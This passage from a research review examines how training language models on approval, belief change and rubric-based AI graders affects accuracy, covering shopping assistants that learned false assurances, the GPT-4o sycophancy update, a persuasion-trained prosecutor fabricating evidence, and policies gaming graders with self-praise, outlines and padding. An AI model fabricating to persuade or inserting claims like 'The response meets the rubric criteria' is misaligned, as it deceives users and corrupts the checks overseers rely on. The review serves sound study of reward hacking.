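The programming result has held up better to criticism. The experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. But the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. A remaining limitation is that the reward came from two easy tests rather than from ratings. The result shows what happens when a policy trains against a weak check, and a rating by someone who can't check properly is only one kind of weak check.

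The calculation above implies that the repaired policy could have become more accurate while also making its remaining errors more convincing, but nobody appears to have tested this on people.

### Satisfied customers who later regret it

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later examined what happens when the policy has all the facts but the person rating it doesn't. It trained shopping assistants that could see a table of each product's features, while the customer could see at most the price and had to ask about everything else. A larger language model played the customers and picked the more satisfying of two conversations. One assistant learned from these immediate judgements, and another from judgements made after the simulated customer had found out whether the purchase met its needs.

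The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants. Utility is −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

| | Trained on immediate satisfaction | Trained on satisfaction in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
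| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row would have given a developer no reason to prefer either assistant. People who used the first assistant did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, and their immediate ratings had no significant correlation with how well they had done. Among people who used the second assistant, ratings and outcomes were correlated.

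*Machine Bullshit* tested what the satisfaction-trained assistants told customers. The researchers controlled the information that one assistant, based on Llama 3 8B, had about a requested feature of the cheapest product. When the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed that it had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the information didn't specify, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's internal beliefs, estimated from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, changed much less than its claims, which indicates that training made it less likely to report the facts rather than more confused about them.

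This limits what the repaired passage experiment can show, because Chandna and colleagues gave the full text to both the policy and the reward model. In the shop, only the policy had the facts, and training on approval made it less truthful. So the information the rater has seems to matter more than the information the policy has.

The shopping scenarios are also an extreme case. Customers are happiest to hear that the cheapest product has everything they want, so whenever it doesn't, the most pleasing answer is false. This resembles the r = −0.8 row of the first table. The training judgements came from a language model rather than from people, and the hindsight method only works where someone can observe or simulate the outcome. A question about the capital of Vanuatu doesn't lead to a purchase that someone could later regret, so the nearest equivalent would be to show raters the correct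 answer before they rate.

### Evidence from released models

The experiments so far used models trained for the purpose. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) looked for similar behaviour in publicly available models. It tested 12 versions of open models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine, with some versions from before post-training (the stage that includes training on preferences) and some from after. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%.

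Asking for citations made the post-trained models fabricate far more, while the three original untuned models fabricated less. The difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. Votes in Search Arena suggested that human raters may have a similar weakness.

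Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven. The study's prediction, made before any data came in, was that post-training would increase fabrication most on questions where it was most tempting, but this did not happen. Post-trained models are also better at following instructions, so they may produce citations because the user asked for some. Only an experiment that changes the reward during training could distinguish between these explanations.

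Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval has misled people in real products, but they distinguish ratings by hired annotators from ratings by users. Shapira and colleagues suggest that users' ratings might be worse because the person who holds the mistaken belief also judges the answer, though they have not tested this conjecture.

The best-documented case is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. One of several changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is the dilution shown in the calculation,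 where a new item can reduce the influence of truth even if the weight on truth stays the same.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the users' reactions. It has not published figures on how the update affected accuracy, and it changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this case how much harm the thumbs-up reward did by itself. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems like this even when users rate the model well.

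## Training on changed beliefs: what happened to accuracy

A developer who distrusts raters' scores for convincingness could instead reward a model for how much it changes people's stated beliefs. This reward would be based on an observed effect rather than an opinion, but it would still not measure truth, because people can be persuaded of falsehoods too. As with best-of-n selection, the effect on accuracy should depend on whether more persuasive drafts also tend to be more accurate.

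### Political conversations in the UK

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested this with 42,357 UK adults over about five months. Many took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Each person rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statements again. The model argued for an assigned position, one of 707 in the study. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

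To measure accuracy, the researchers had a language model extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A second model with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample, its scores correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.84. Of all the claims, 81% were accurate. This measures the accuracy of the facts a model used to support a position, since many of the positions have no correct answer.

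Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In the first, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict belief change. At each turn, the persuading model generated 12 replies (20 in the last experiment), and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted belief change. This is best-of-n selection repeated throughout a conversation, and it leaves the persuading model unchanged. The second was supervised fine-tuning, which trained the persuading model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

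| Effect on two open Llama models | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (could be chance) | +4.89 points |

Without either method, the Llama models had a persuasive effect of 7.3 points, and the reward model increased it by nearly a third. The reward model also made them slightly less accurate, with about one more inaccurate claim in every 45. It added only 0.63 points of persuasion to commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, perhaps because their drafts differed less from one another.

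The fine-tuning result shows that training on persuasive material doesn't have to make a model less accurate. The improvement may be because some of the conversations came from GPT-4o, which made fewer inaccurate claims than the smaller Llama model. If the effects of the two methods add up, a model with both would be about 2.6 points more persuasive than one with neither, and its share of accurate claims would be about 2.7 points higher.

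It isn't settled which kind of training persuades better. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested two kinds in sequence with 835 people who read short texts on ten political issues. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the model before that stage. Preference training on pairs of arguments, in which the preferred argument had shifted earlier readers' beliefs more, added only another 0.03, which could easily be chance. A reward based on belief shift can therefore fail to make a model more persuasive. The study's outcome was attitude change, so it doesn't show what happened to accuracy.

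Other changes in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments reduced accuracy far more than the reward model did. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, it became more persuasive and made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The March 2025 version was also 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI's training methods aren't public, so it isn't possible to tell from this comparison whether a reward for persuasiveness was responsible.

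The researchers also estimated the effects of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. The persuasive effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and 30.0% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. The number of claims per conversation rose from 5.6 to 22.5. Multiplying these averages gives about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of five, so inaccurate claims increased much faster than accurate ones.

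### An AI juror at the Old Bailey

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* describes a more direct test, in which reinforcement learning changed the policy itself. The researchers used records of trials at London's Old Bailey criminal court from 1674 to 1913. One language model played the prosecutor and received a list of the evidence. It made three speeches to another language model playing a juror, which stated the probability of guilt after each speech. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The researchers instructed the prosecutor to be honest, and they counted any specific fact that was in neither the evidence nor the description of the charge as a fabrication.

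Fabrication increased most with a "stubborn" juror, who initially put the probability of guilt at 10%. Before training, a prosecutor model with 4 billion parameters raised that estimate by 49 percentage points, to about 59%. After 100 training steps, it raised the estimate by 86 points, to about 96%. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the increase grew from 37 points to 86. Meanwhile, fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained model used false information in nearly all trials with the stubborn juror and in 73% of trials with a neutral juror, who started at 50%.

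Some of the inventions were absurd. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a public house, although the court records end in 1913. Such a claim would presumably have made most human jurors stop trusting the prosecutor.

The AI juror had little reason to be suspicious, because it could not see the evidence list and was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that "the evidence they do reveal is always true". The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much fabrication people would tolerate, but a better one to what happens when a rater has to take an answer's facts on trust, as the shopping assistants' customers did in the earlier experiment with hindsight ratings.

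Qwen3.5-35B-A3B served as both the juror and the auditor that counted fabrications. As the auditor, it had the evidence list and instructions to compare the speeches with it, and could then identify the kind of fabrications that had swayed it towards conviction as the juror. Doctoral students who checked 30 trials agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts on forbidden strategies, with a kappa of 0.81. The difference between the two roles suggests that a receiver's access to the evidence can matter more than its general ability.

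The prosecutor models also invented more facts when they had to persuade a buyer to view a house or advise a patient on nutrition, tasks that were not part of their training. The 8-billion-parameter model's fabrications more than doubled.

### Deception or hallucination

An invented fact is a deception if the model recognises that the evidence doesn't support it, and a hallucination if the model mistakes it for part of the record. To distinguish them, the researchers collected fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked the prosecutor models whether each claim about the case was true. In one version of the test, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, the model was back in the middle of the trial, and the judge interrupted with a question it had to answer truthfully.

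Models sometimes accepted the fabricated claims as true, more often in the middle of the trial. On the same set of claims, models from later in training made more mistakes than earlier ones. The researchers conclude that fabrication comes from both deception and hallucination. Training on belief shift therefore seems to have made the models both worse at recognising fabrications and more likely to produce them.

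Some of the extra mistakes during the trial could be deception, because a prosecutor model that would lie to a juror may also lie to a judge. The questions asked outside the trial are better evidence of hallucination, because the model had nobody to persuade.

### Sales, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded models for winning over an audience with sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two messages and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like. The models then trained on the message that most of them chose. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. Because the reward is based on a choice between two messages, it is closer to ordinary preference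 data than to a measured change in belief.

The table shows the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience chose the trained model's message over one from the same model before training, so 50% means no improvement. The other columns give the share of messages that an AI checker flagged, before and after training.

| | Qwen: win rate | Qwen: flagged | Llama: win rate | Llama: flagged |
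|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: figures not in the source | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media: figures not in the source | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

El and Zou mostly report relative increases, which make small changes look large. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, which is still a substantial change. But the 14.0% rise in Llama's misrepresentation amounts to only about three more sales pitches in 1,024. The abstract pairs this 14.0% with a 6.3% increase in sales, although in the detailed results the two figures come from different training methods.

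The evidence that competition for approval harms accuracy is mixed. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained fewer unsupported figures. When the researchers repeated the experiments with audience members described by age, sex, education and income instead of short biographies, disinformation in elections did not increase on average, but misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18.0%.

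The disinformation check is also an imperfect measure of truth. It flags any number missing from the source, even a correct one, and doesn't detect false statements without numbers. An unsupported number still shows that a model broke its instructions, which were to stay faithful to the source.

El and Zou tested one of the gains on people. Participants chose the trained Llama model's product description over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% from the simulated customers. The simulation therefore predicted people's preferences well in one task, but this result doesn't show whether people would have noticed or punished the false claims. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrication because they can draw on outside knowledge.

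### Did the false claims do the persuading?

Developers need to know whether inaccurate claims help persuade people or are a by-product of persuasion. Removing a by-product should reduce persuasiveness only slightly, but if the inaccurate claims help persuade people, training will keep bringing them back unless something else in the reward prevents it.

Hackenburg and colleagues favour the by-product explanation. In their data, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and models that make more claims may also make more mistakes. The researchers also told one Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but its estimated persuasiveness was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion once the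 researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

The fabrication test was weak, however, because the instruction barely changed the model's behaviour. In conversations with ten claims each, an increase of 2.51 percentage points means about one extra false claim every four conversations. Even if false claims were unusually persuasive, so few of them could hardly have changed opinions measurably.

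The Old Bailey study seems to suggest the opposite. It analysed 8,800 trials and measured how each of 42 persuasion strategies was related to the juror's final belief, after adjusting for the case, the model and the instructions. Giving false information, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what probability to assign were among the strategies with the strongest positive links. Some honest strategies, including logical argument, also had strong links.

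But this analysis did not adjust for the number of claims. A prosecutor who makes 20 claims is more likely to include a false one than a prosecutor who makes five, and may also be more persuasive for other reasons. The same correlation could appear even if the false claims did not themselves make the prosecutor more persuasive. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because only Hackenburg and colleagues separated the effect of false claims from that of the number of claims.

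The tasks also differed in how much true material was available. On a political issue, a model can usually find more accurate facts for either side. An Old Bailey prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three speeches of about 500 words to fill. After using the helpful items, the prosecutor had to invent any further evidence.

A study of conspiracy theories comes closer to testing this explanation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to an AI assigned to argue for or against a theory they were unsure of. A fact-checking model judged 91% of the theories false in the first three experiments, so the AI arguing in favour usually had little true evidence to draw on. The models were instructed to persuade but had no special training for it, except that the one in the first experiment had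 lost its safeguards.

With the standard version of GPT-4o, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9 points. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance, although 22.8% of the factual claims in favour were false, compared with 4.5% of those against. In the next experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in favour fell to 5.9%, and arguing for the theory raised belief by 4.6 points. Arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0 points.

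Part of that drop came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory at all. But even when it did, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's. This suggests that some of the standard model's effect came from false claims, although the instruction may also have made the model more cautious in other ways.

Models that made more false claims were not always more persuasive. In the last experiment, 88.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's claims in favour of the theories were false, and it raised belief by 16.1 points. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, with 40.7% of its claims false. Because these models differ in many ways, the comparison is weak evidence about cause, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that falsehoods are especially persuasive.

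The results are consistent with each other if people and AI receivers respond to what looks like relevant evidence and often can't tell whether it is true. Costello and colleagues suggest this about their own participants, who could not check facts during the conversation. False claims would then add little persuasiveness when a model has plenty of true ones, and a great deal when it has no more true ones to offer. Training a model on persuasion would therefore be dangerous on questions where the model has taken the wrong side, or where honesty requires admitting that the evidence is thin. A direct test would vary the number of claims and the share of false ones separately, with the same human readers.

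### Ratings and other ways of measuring the effect

Costello and colleagues also asked participants to rate the AI, so their data show what a rubric that scored convincingness would have rewarded. In the first experiment, participants rated the strength of the arguments for the conspiracy theory at 4.11 out of 5, and the arguments against it at 3.84. They also rated the misleading AI as more informative (6.15 out of 10, compared with 5.14) and more collaborative, but rated both as about equally unbiased. The ratings in the second experiment followed the same pattern.

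Some of the difference may be because participants had chosen theories they half believed, so an AI that argued against one was challenging them. In one sentence of the paper, about all four experiments combined, the AI that argued against the theories has the higher ratings. This conflicts with the results of the individual experiments and with the paper's discussion, and may be a mistake.

In the first experiment, arguing against the theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far. The average belief shift doesn't show this difference, so a reward based on it would score the two sides about equally. A reward for large shifts would favour the accurate side, which argued against the theory.

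The truth had a much larger advantage in what people were willing to say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the AI was told to argue for the theory, that share rose by less than nine points with three of the four models, and all three increases could be due to chance. With the fourth, GPT-5.2, it fell by 20.8 points because the model mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions. The posts were never published, so these are stated intentions. Still, asking whether readers would repeat a claim under their own name may be a safer measure than asking whether an answer convinced them.

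### What reduced the false claims

Telling the model to be accurate is the simplest safeguard. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, this instruction cut the persuasive effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by about two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against it roughly unchanged. In 14.8% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to support the theory, it didn't try, and often argued against it. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. By a rough calculation from the published figures, they account for about two-fifths of the reduction in persuasive effect, and the rest comes from weaker persuasion in the other conversations.

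The accuracy instruction did not prevent paltering, because the model could make mostly accurate claims while selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context. In the most accurate quarter of conversations under this instruction, belief in the theory still rose by 5.1 points.

Instructions also become much less reliable once a model is training on persuasion. El and Zou told their models to stay faithful to the facts, and the Old Bailey prosecutor was told to be honest. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* also reports a test of stronger instructions, which defined 31 permitted strategies and 11 forbidden ones for the prosecutor. Before training, these instructions reduced the number of forbidden strategies per trial by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one. During training on belief shift, both models soon returned to the forbidden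 strategies, and their written reasoning sometimes referred to the rules they were breaking.

Fine-tuning the models on clean examples first worked better, but the benefit also faded. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 614 trials that GPT-5.4-mini had written without any forbidden strategies. This cut the smaller model's use of forbidden strategies by 45.1% before reinforcement learning began. Their use rose again during reinforcement learning, although the model still behaved better than one that had started without the examples.

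Penalties had a more lasting effect because they changed the reward itself. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden strategy that the auditor found in a trial. After 200 training steps, the two models used about 56% fewer forbidden strategies. Their belief shift improved by only 26 to 27%, however, compared with about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one in the original runs without penalties. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's examples gave a better compromise:

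| After 200 steps with penalties | Forbidden strategies | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, no examples first | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Smaller model, examples first | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Larger model, no examples first | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Larger model, examples first | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The penalties reduced coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what to believe, more than they reduced distortions of the facts. One reason may be that a trial with one fabrication lost the same 0.3 as a trial with six, so after the first fabrication the prosecutor could add more without further penalty. Penalizing each false claim would close that loophole, but it could also discourage the model from making many claims, even true ones.

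After training with an additional objective, the models could identify invented evidence almost perfectly, but they kept fabricating and used about as many forbidden strategies as before. If the reward depends only on whether the juror believes a claim, a convincing false claim still earns it, even when the model can recognise the claim as false.

Measuring belief after a correction might help more. After Costello and colleagues' first experiment, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory talked to a second AI that corrected the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. If the reward had been based on belief after the correction, the misleading AI would have received a negative score, much as the shopping assistant's false assurances showed up in ratings made in hindsight. This approach would require a reliable source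 of corrections, and none of these studies trained a model that way.

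## Using an AI grader to apply the rubric

The auditor that penalised the Old Bailey prosecutor was a language model that compared speeches with a written list of rules. During 2025 and 2026, it became common for developers to train models in a similar way, with an AI grader scoring each answer against a rubric and the score used as the reward. Training on mathematics and programming often doesn't need an AI grader because an answer key or a set of tests supplies the reward, but medical advice and scientific explanations usually have neither.

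### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each prompt has its own list of criteria, often written by language models, and each criterion has a weight. The AI grader reads an answer and returns yes or no for every criterion. The reward, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chasing the Tail*, is the weighted share of criteria that the answer satisfies:

reward = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

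Each w is a weight, and each g is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Some rubrics also list faults, and an answer either earns points for avoiding them or loses points for having them. For each prompt, the policy generates a batch of answers, often 16, and training makes the ones that score above the batch's average more likely.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives some rubric criteria for a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature. An answer earns 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature, 9 for mentioning that water absorbs heat when it ionises, and 4 for noting that a pH value should come with the temperature of the measurement. If these were the whole rubric, an answer that met only the first and third criteria would score 14/23, or 0.61.

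Specific criteria like these have an advantage over an overall rating because they state the facts, so even a grader that is weak at chemistry can detect when an answer leaves one out. But the reward doesn't depend on anything outside the list. An answer could meet all three criteria, wrongly conclude that hot water is acidic (pure water stays neutral when heated), and still score 1.

### When the grader gives credit too easily

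In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors by the grader from gaps in the rubric. To find grader errors, they had stronger models apply the same rubric to the same answers. To find gaps, they had strong models compare answers, first using the rubric and then without it.

The researchers, from Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. The grader was either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap, or GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 formed a reference panel that was not used in training.

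Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria for which answers had newly earned credit since the previous check. Their main measure, the exploitation rate, is the share of that credit, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

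GPT-4o-mini's grading had looked only modestly worse than the panel's before the policy was trained. On the untrained model's medical answers, it agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and gave undeserved credit on 10.3%. On another set of answers, marked by medical experts, its agreement with the experts scored 76.3 out of 100, while the panel models scored about 80. Training made the difference large because it favoured whatever the grader wrongly accepted. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

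The damage also showed up on HealthBench, a separate test that uses rubrics written by physicians. The medical model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its improvement.

Using language models, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three types. One criterion in their data illustrates all three. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. (The sample errors are invented.)

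- Partial fulfilment (36.0%): the grader accepts an answer that meets only part of the criterion, such as one that mentions the increase in plasma but not the dilution.
- Implied content (34.6%): the grader credits something the answer never states, perhaps inferring the increase in plasma from a remark that mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy.
- Loose matching (29.4%): the grader accepts a related statement, such as that pregnancy affects the blood.

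The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was almost the same. A better grader therefore seems to make fewer errors, but of the same kinds.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Even with the strong grader, training made answers worse in ways that the rubric barely covered. The panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the medical rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table gives the panel's average scores without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

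| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weights in the rubrics may explain this. Criteria for the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear style, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that required the grader to check whether the answer was correct had 3.6%, about a third as much as those for style and communication. During training, the model met many more of the presence criteria, and its answers nearly tripled in length. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to any answer.

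This is a reward for seeming complete. It resembles a reward for persuasiveness, because both let an answer score well on a quality that is easier to see than truth. But nobody asked the judges how convincing the answers were, and without the rubric they mostly preferred the shorter originals. The experiment shows what can happen when a rubric gives truth very little weight, but it is only indirect evidence about a rubric that scores convincingness.

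The factual correctness score fell, but the judges' instructions tied it to the number of errors: an answer with one or two got 5, and an answer with five or more got 1. A longer answer with the same share of errors would therefore score lower. As training progressed, answers that satisfied more of the presence criteria contained more incorrect claims, but the share of incorrect claims was no higher. The lower score doesn't mean that the model became less reliable sentence by sentence, but the additional errors are still bad for a patient, who may act on any one of them.

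The drop was also smaller on HealthBench questions, where factual correctness fell by 0.42 points and overall quality by 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each set-up only once, used AI judges for these comparisons, and didn't test whether changing the weights would prevent the decline.

### Answers that vouch for themselves

A model can also earn credit by stating in its answer that the answer deserves it. Wang, Shi and colleagues found this in a model that had first learned to imitate the answers of a larger model, which had seen the rubrics and been told to maximise its score. They then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, using another language model, Qwen3-32B, as the grader.

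One task was to derive a formula in statistical physics. The trained model's answer described a derivation instead of giving one. It included the claims that it was "at least 7000 words long" and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave it full marks. An answer with actual formulas, from a differently trained model, scored 0.648.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the model's answers. The researchers had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, with new instructions to give no credit for mere claims of correctness or compliance and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion about content. The average score for all answers, flagged or not, fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A script that checked the quotations accounted for only about 0.02 of that drop, so the grader could recognise the trick once its instructions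 described it.

Better instructions are an easy remedy, but the researchers used them to mark answers after training, so a policy trained against the stricter grader might learn another way to exploit it. Something similar happened when they removed the instruction to maximise the score from the larger model's prompt, and the smaller model learned to write outlines of answers. Asked to explain why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote notes on what to "discuss" and "provide", and earned 30 points out of 30. Stricter grading reduced that model's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

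Both problems were rare in a model that was trained differently before reinforcement learning. It wrote its own answers and learned, at each word, to match the larger model's predictions of the next word. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. The researchers suggest that a model that imitates complete answers may pick up phrases about meeting the requirements, which the grader then rewards.

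Rewarding self-praise can make a model perform worse than it did before training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in a controlled experiment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained self-praise. Their model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training on the rubric alone, and 36.1 after training on the rubric plus the bonus. The bonus was deliberately large, so an ordinary grader's bias toward self-praise would probably do less damage.

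The researchers also rewarded particular words, formats and tones in separate runs. The policy generally began to exploit a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers. This is worrying because persuasiveness often accompanies good answers, so a policy might begin to exploit a reward for persuasive wording early in training, although the experiment did not test this.

### How far wording sways AI graders

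Self-praise is an extreme case, and the evidence on ordinary persuasive writing is more mixed. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to mathematical solutions. All 14 AI graders tested were susceptible, and often gave incorrect solutions higher scores as a result. GPT-4o, the most robust, raised its scores by up to 4.2%.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, compared persuasive arguments with ordinary explanations. They had 14 graders judge whether answers to questions about images were correct. Without an explanation, the graders accepted 57.6% of the wrong answers on average. An ordinary explanation raised this rate by 12.7 percentage points, and a deliberately persuasive argument by 12.5. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, and those with stronger rhetoric were no more effective than the others.

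Explanations also led the graders to accept more of the correct answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. On average, explanations made the graders more lenient without clearly affecting their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This leniency may have little effect on how answers in a batch are ranked if they all have explanations. But if only some do, training could teach the policy to add a plausible explanation whether or not the answer is right.

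Explanations made some graders more lenient, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more of the wrong answers when explanations were included. Explanations with no specific content made the graders slightly stricter on average, so extra text alone can't account for the increased leniency.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) found that confident and authoritative wording had large effects on the one model it tested. The model answered questions after reading a note that argued for a wrong answer. An assertive note raised the error rate by 16 percentage points more than a hedged one, or by 27 points if the note also gave a reason. Attributing the note to an organiser or a professor instead of another participant added about 10 points, or 25 with a reason. The study didn't test grading, but a grader without a reference answer also has to decide what is true while reading someone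 else's claim.

These findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Cai and colleagues compared persuasive arguments with plain ones, which may already have sounded confident, while the study of notes compared assertive wording with hedged wording. In the trivia game described earlier, hedging also affected people much more than emphasis did. AI graders may share the human bias against hedging without strongly favoring extra rhetoric. None of these studies had graders apply a list of specific criteria. Such a list should reduce the influence of tone, although the results for answers that contained assurances of their own quality show that it doesn't eliminate it.

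### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

Adding sentences to an answer can raise a reward for coverage but seldom lowers it. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a measure of precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. An AI grader judges whether each sentence is correct. To measure necessity, the method gives each criterion one credit and divides it equally among the sentences that address it, so repeating a point only splits the credit among more sentences. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, which the grader also sets.

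The combined reward, called FORK, is a weighted harmonic mean, one of the aggregation rules compared earlier. With P for precision and R for coverage of the rubric, it is

FORK = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

A β above 1 gives coverage more weight. Suppose β is 1 and an answer has ten sentences, six of them necessary and correct, and covers 40% of the rubric. Its reward is 0.48. Adding ten more sentences, only one of them useful, might raise coverage to 45%, which would increase a reward based on coverage alone, but precision would drop from 60% to 35% and this reward would fall to 0.39.

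Ryu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with several rewards. The table shows results on medical prompts, with β set to 1. GPT-5.4 judged the answers.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate over original model | Factual correctness (1–7) | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 4.90 | 2,432 |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.77 | 9,195 |
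| Coverage, with two generic criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.76 | 8,457 |
| Coverage, with new criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 4.05 | 8,736 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 4.81 | 3,533 |

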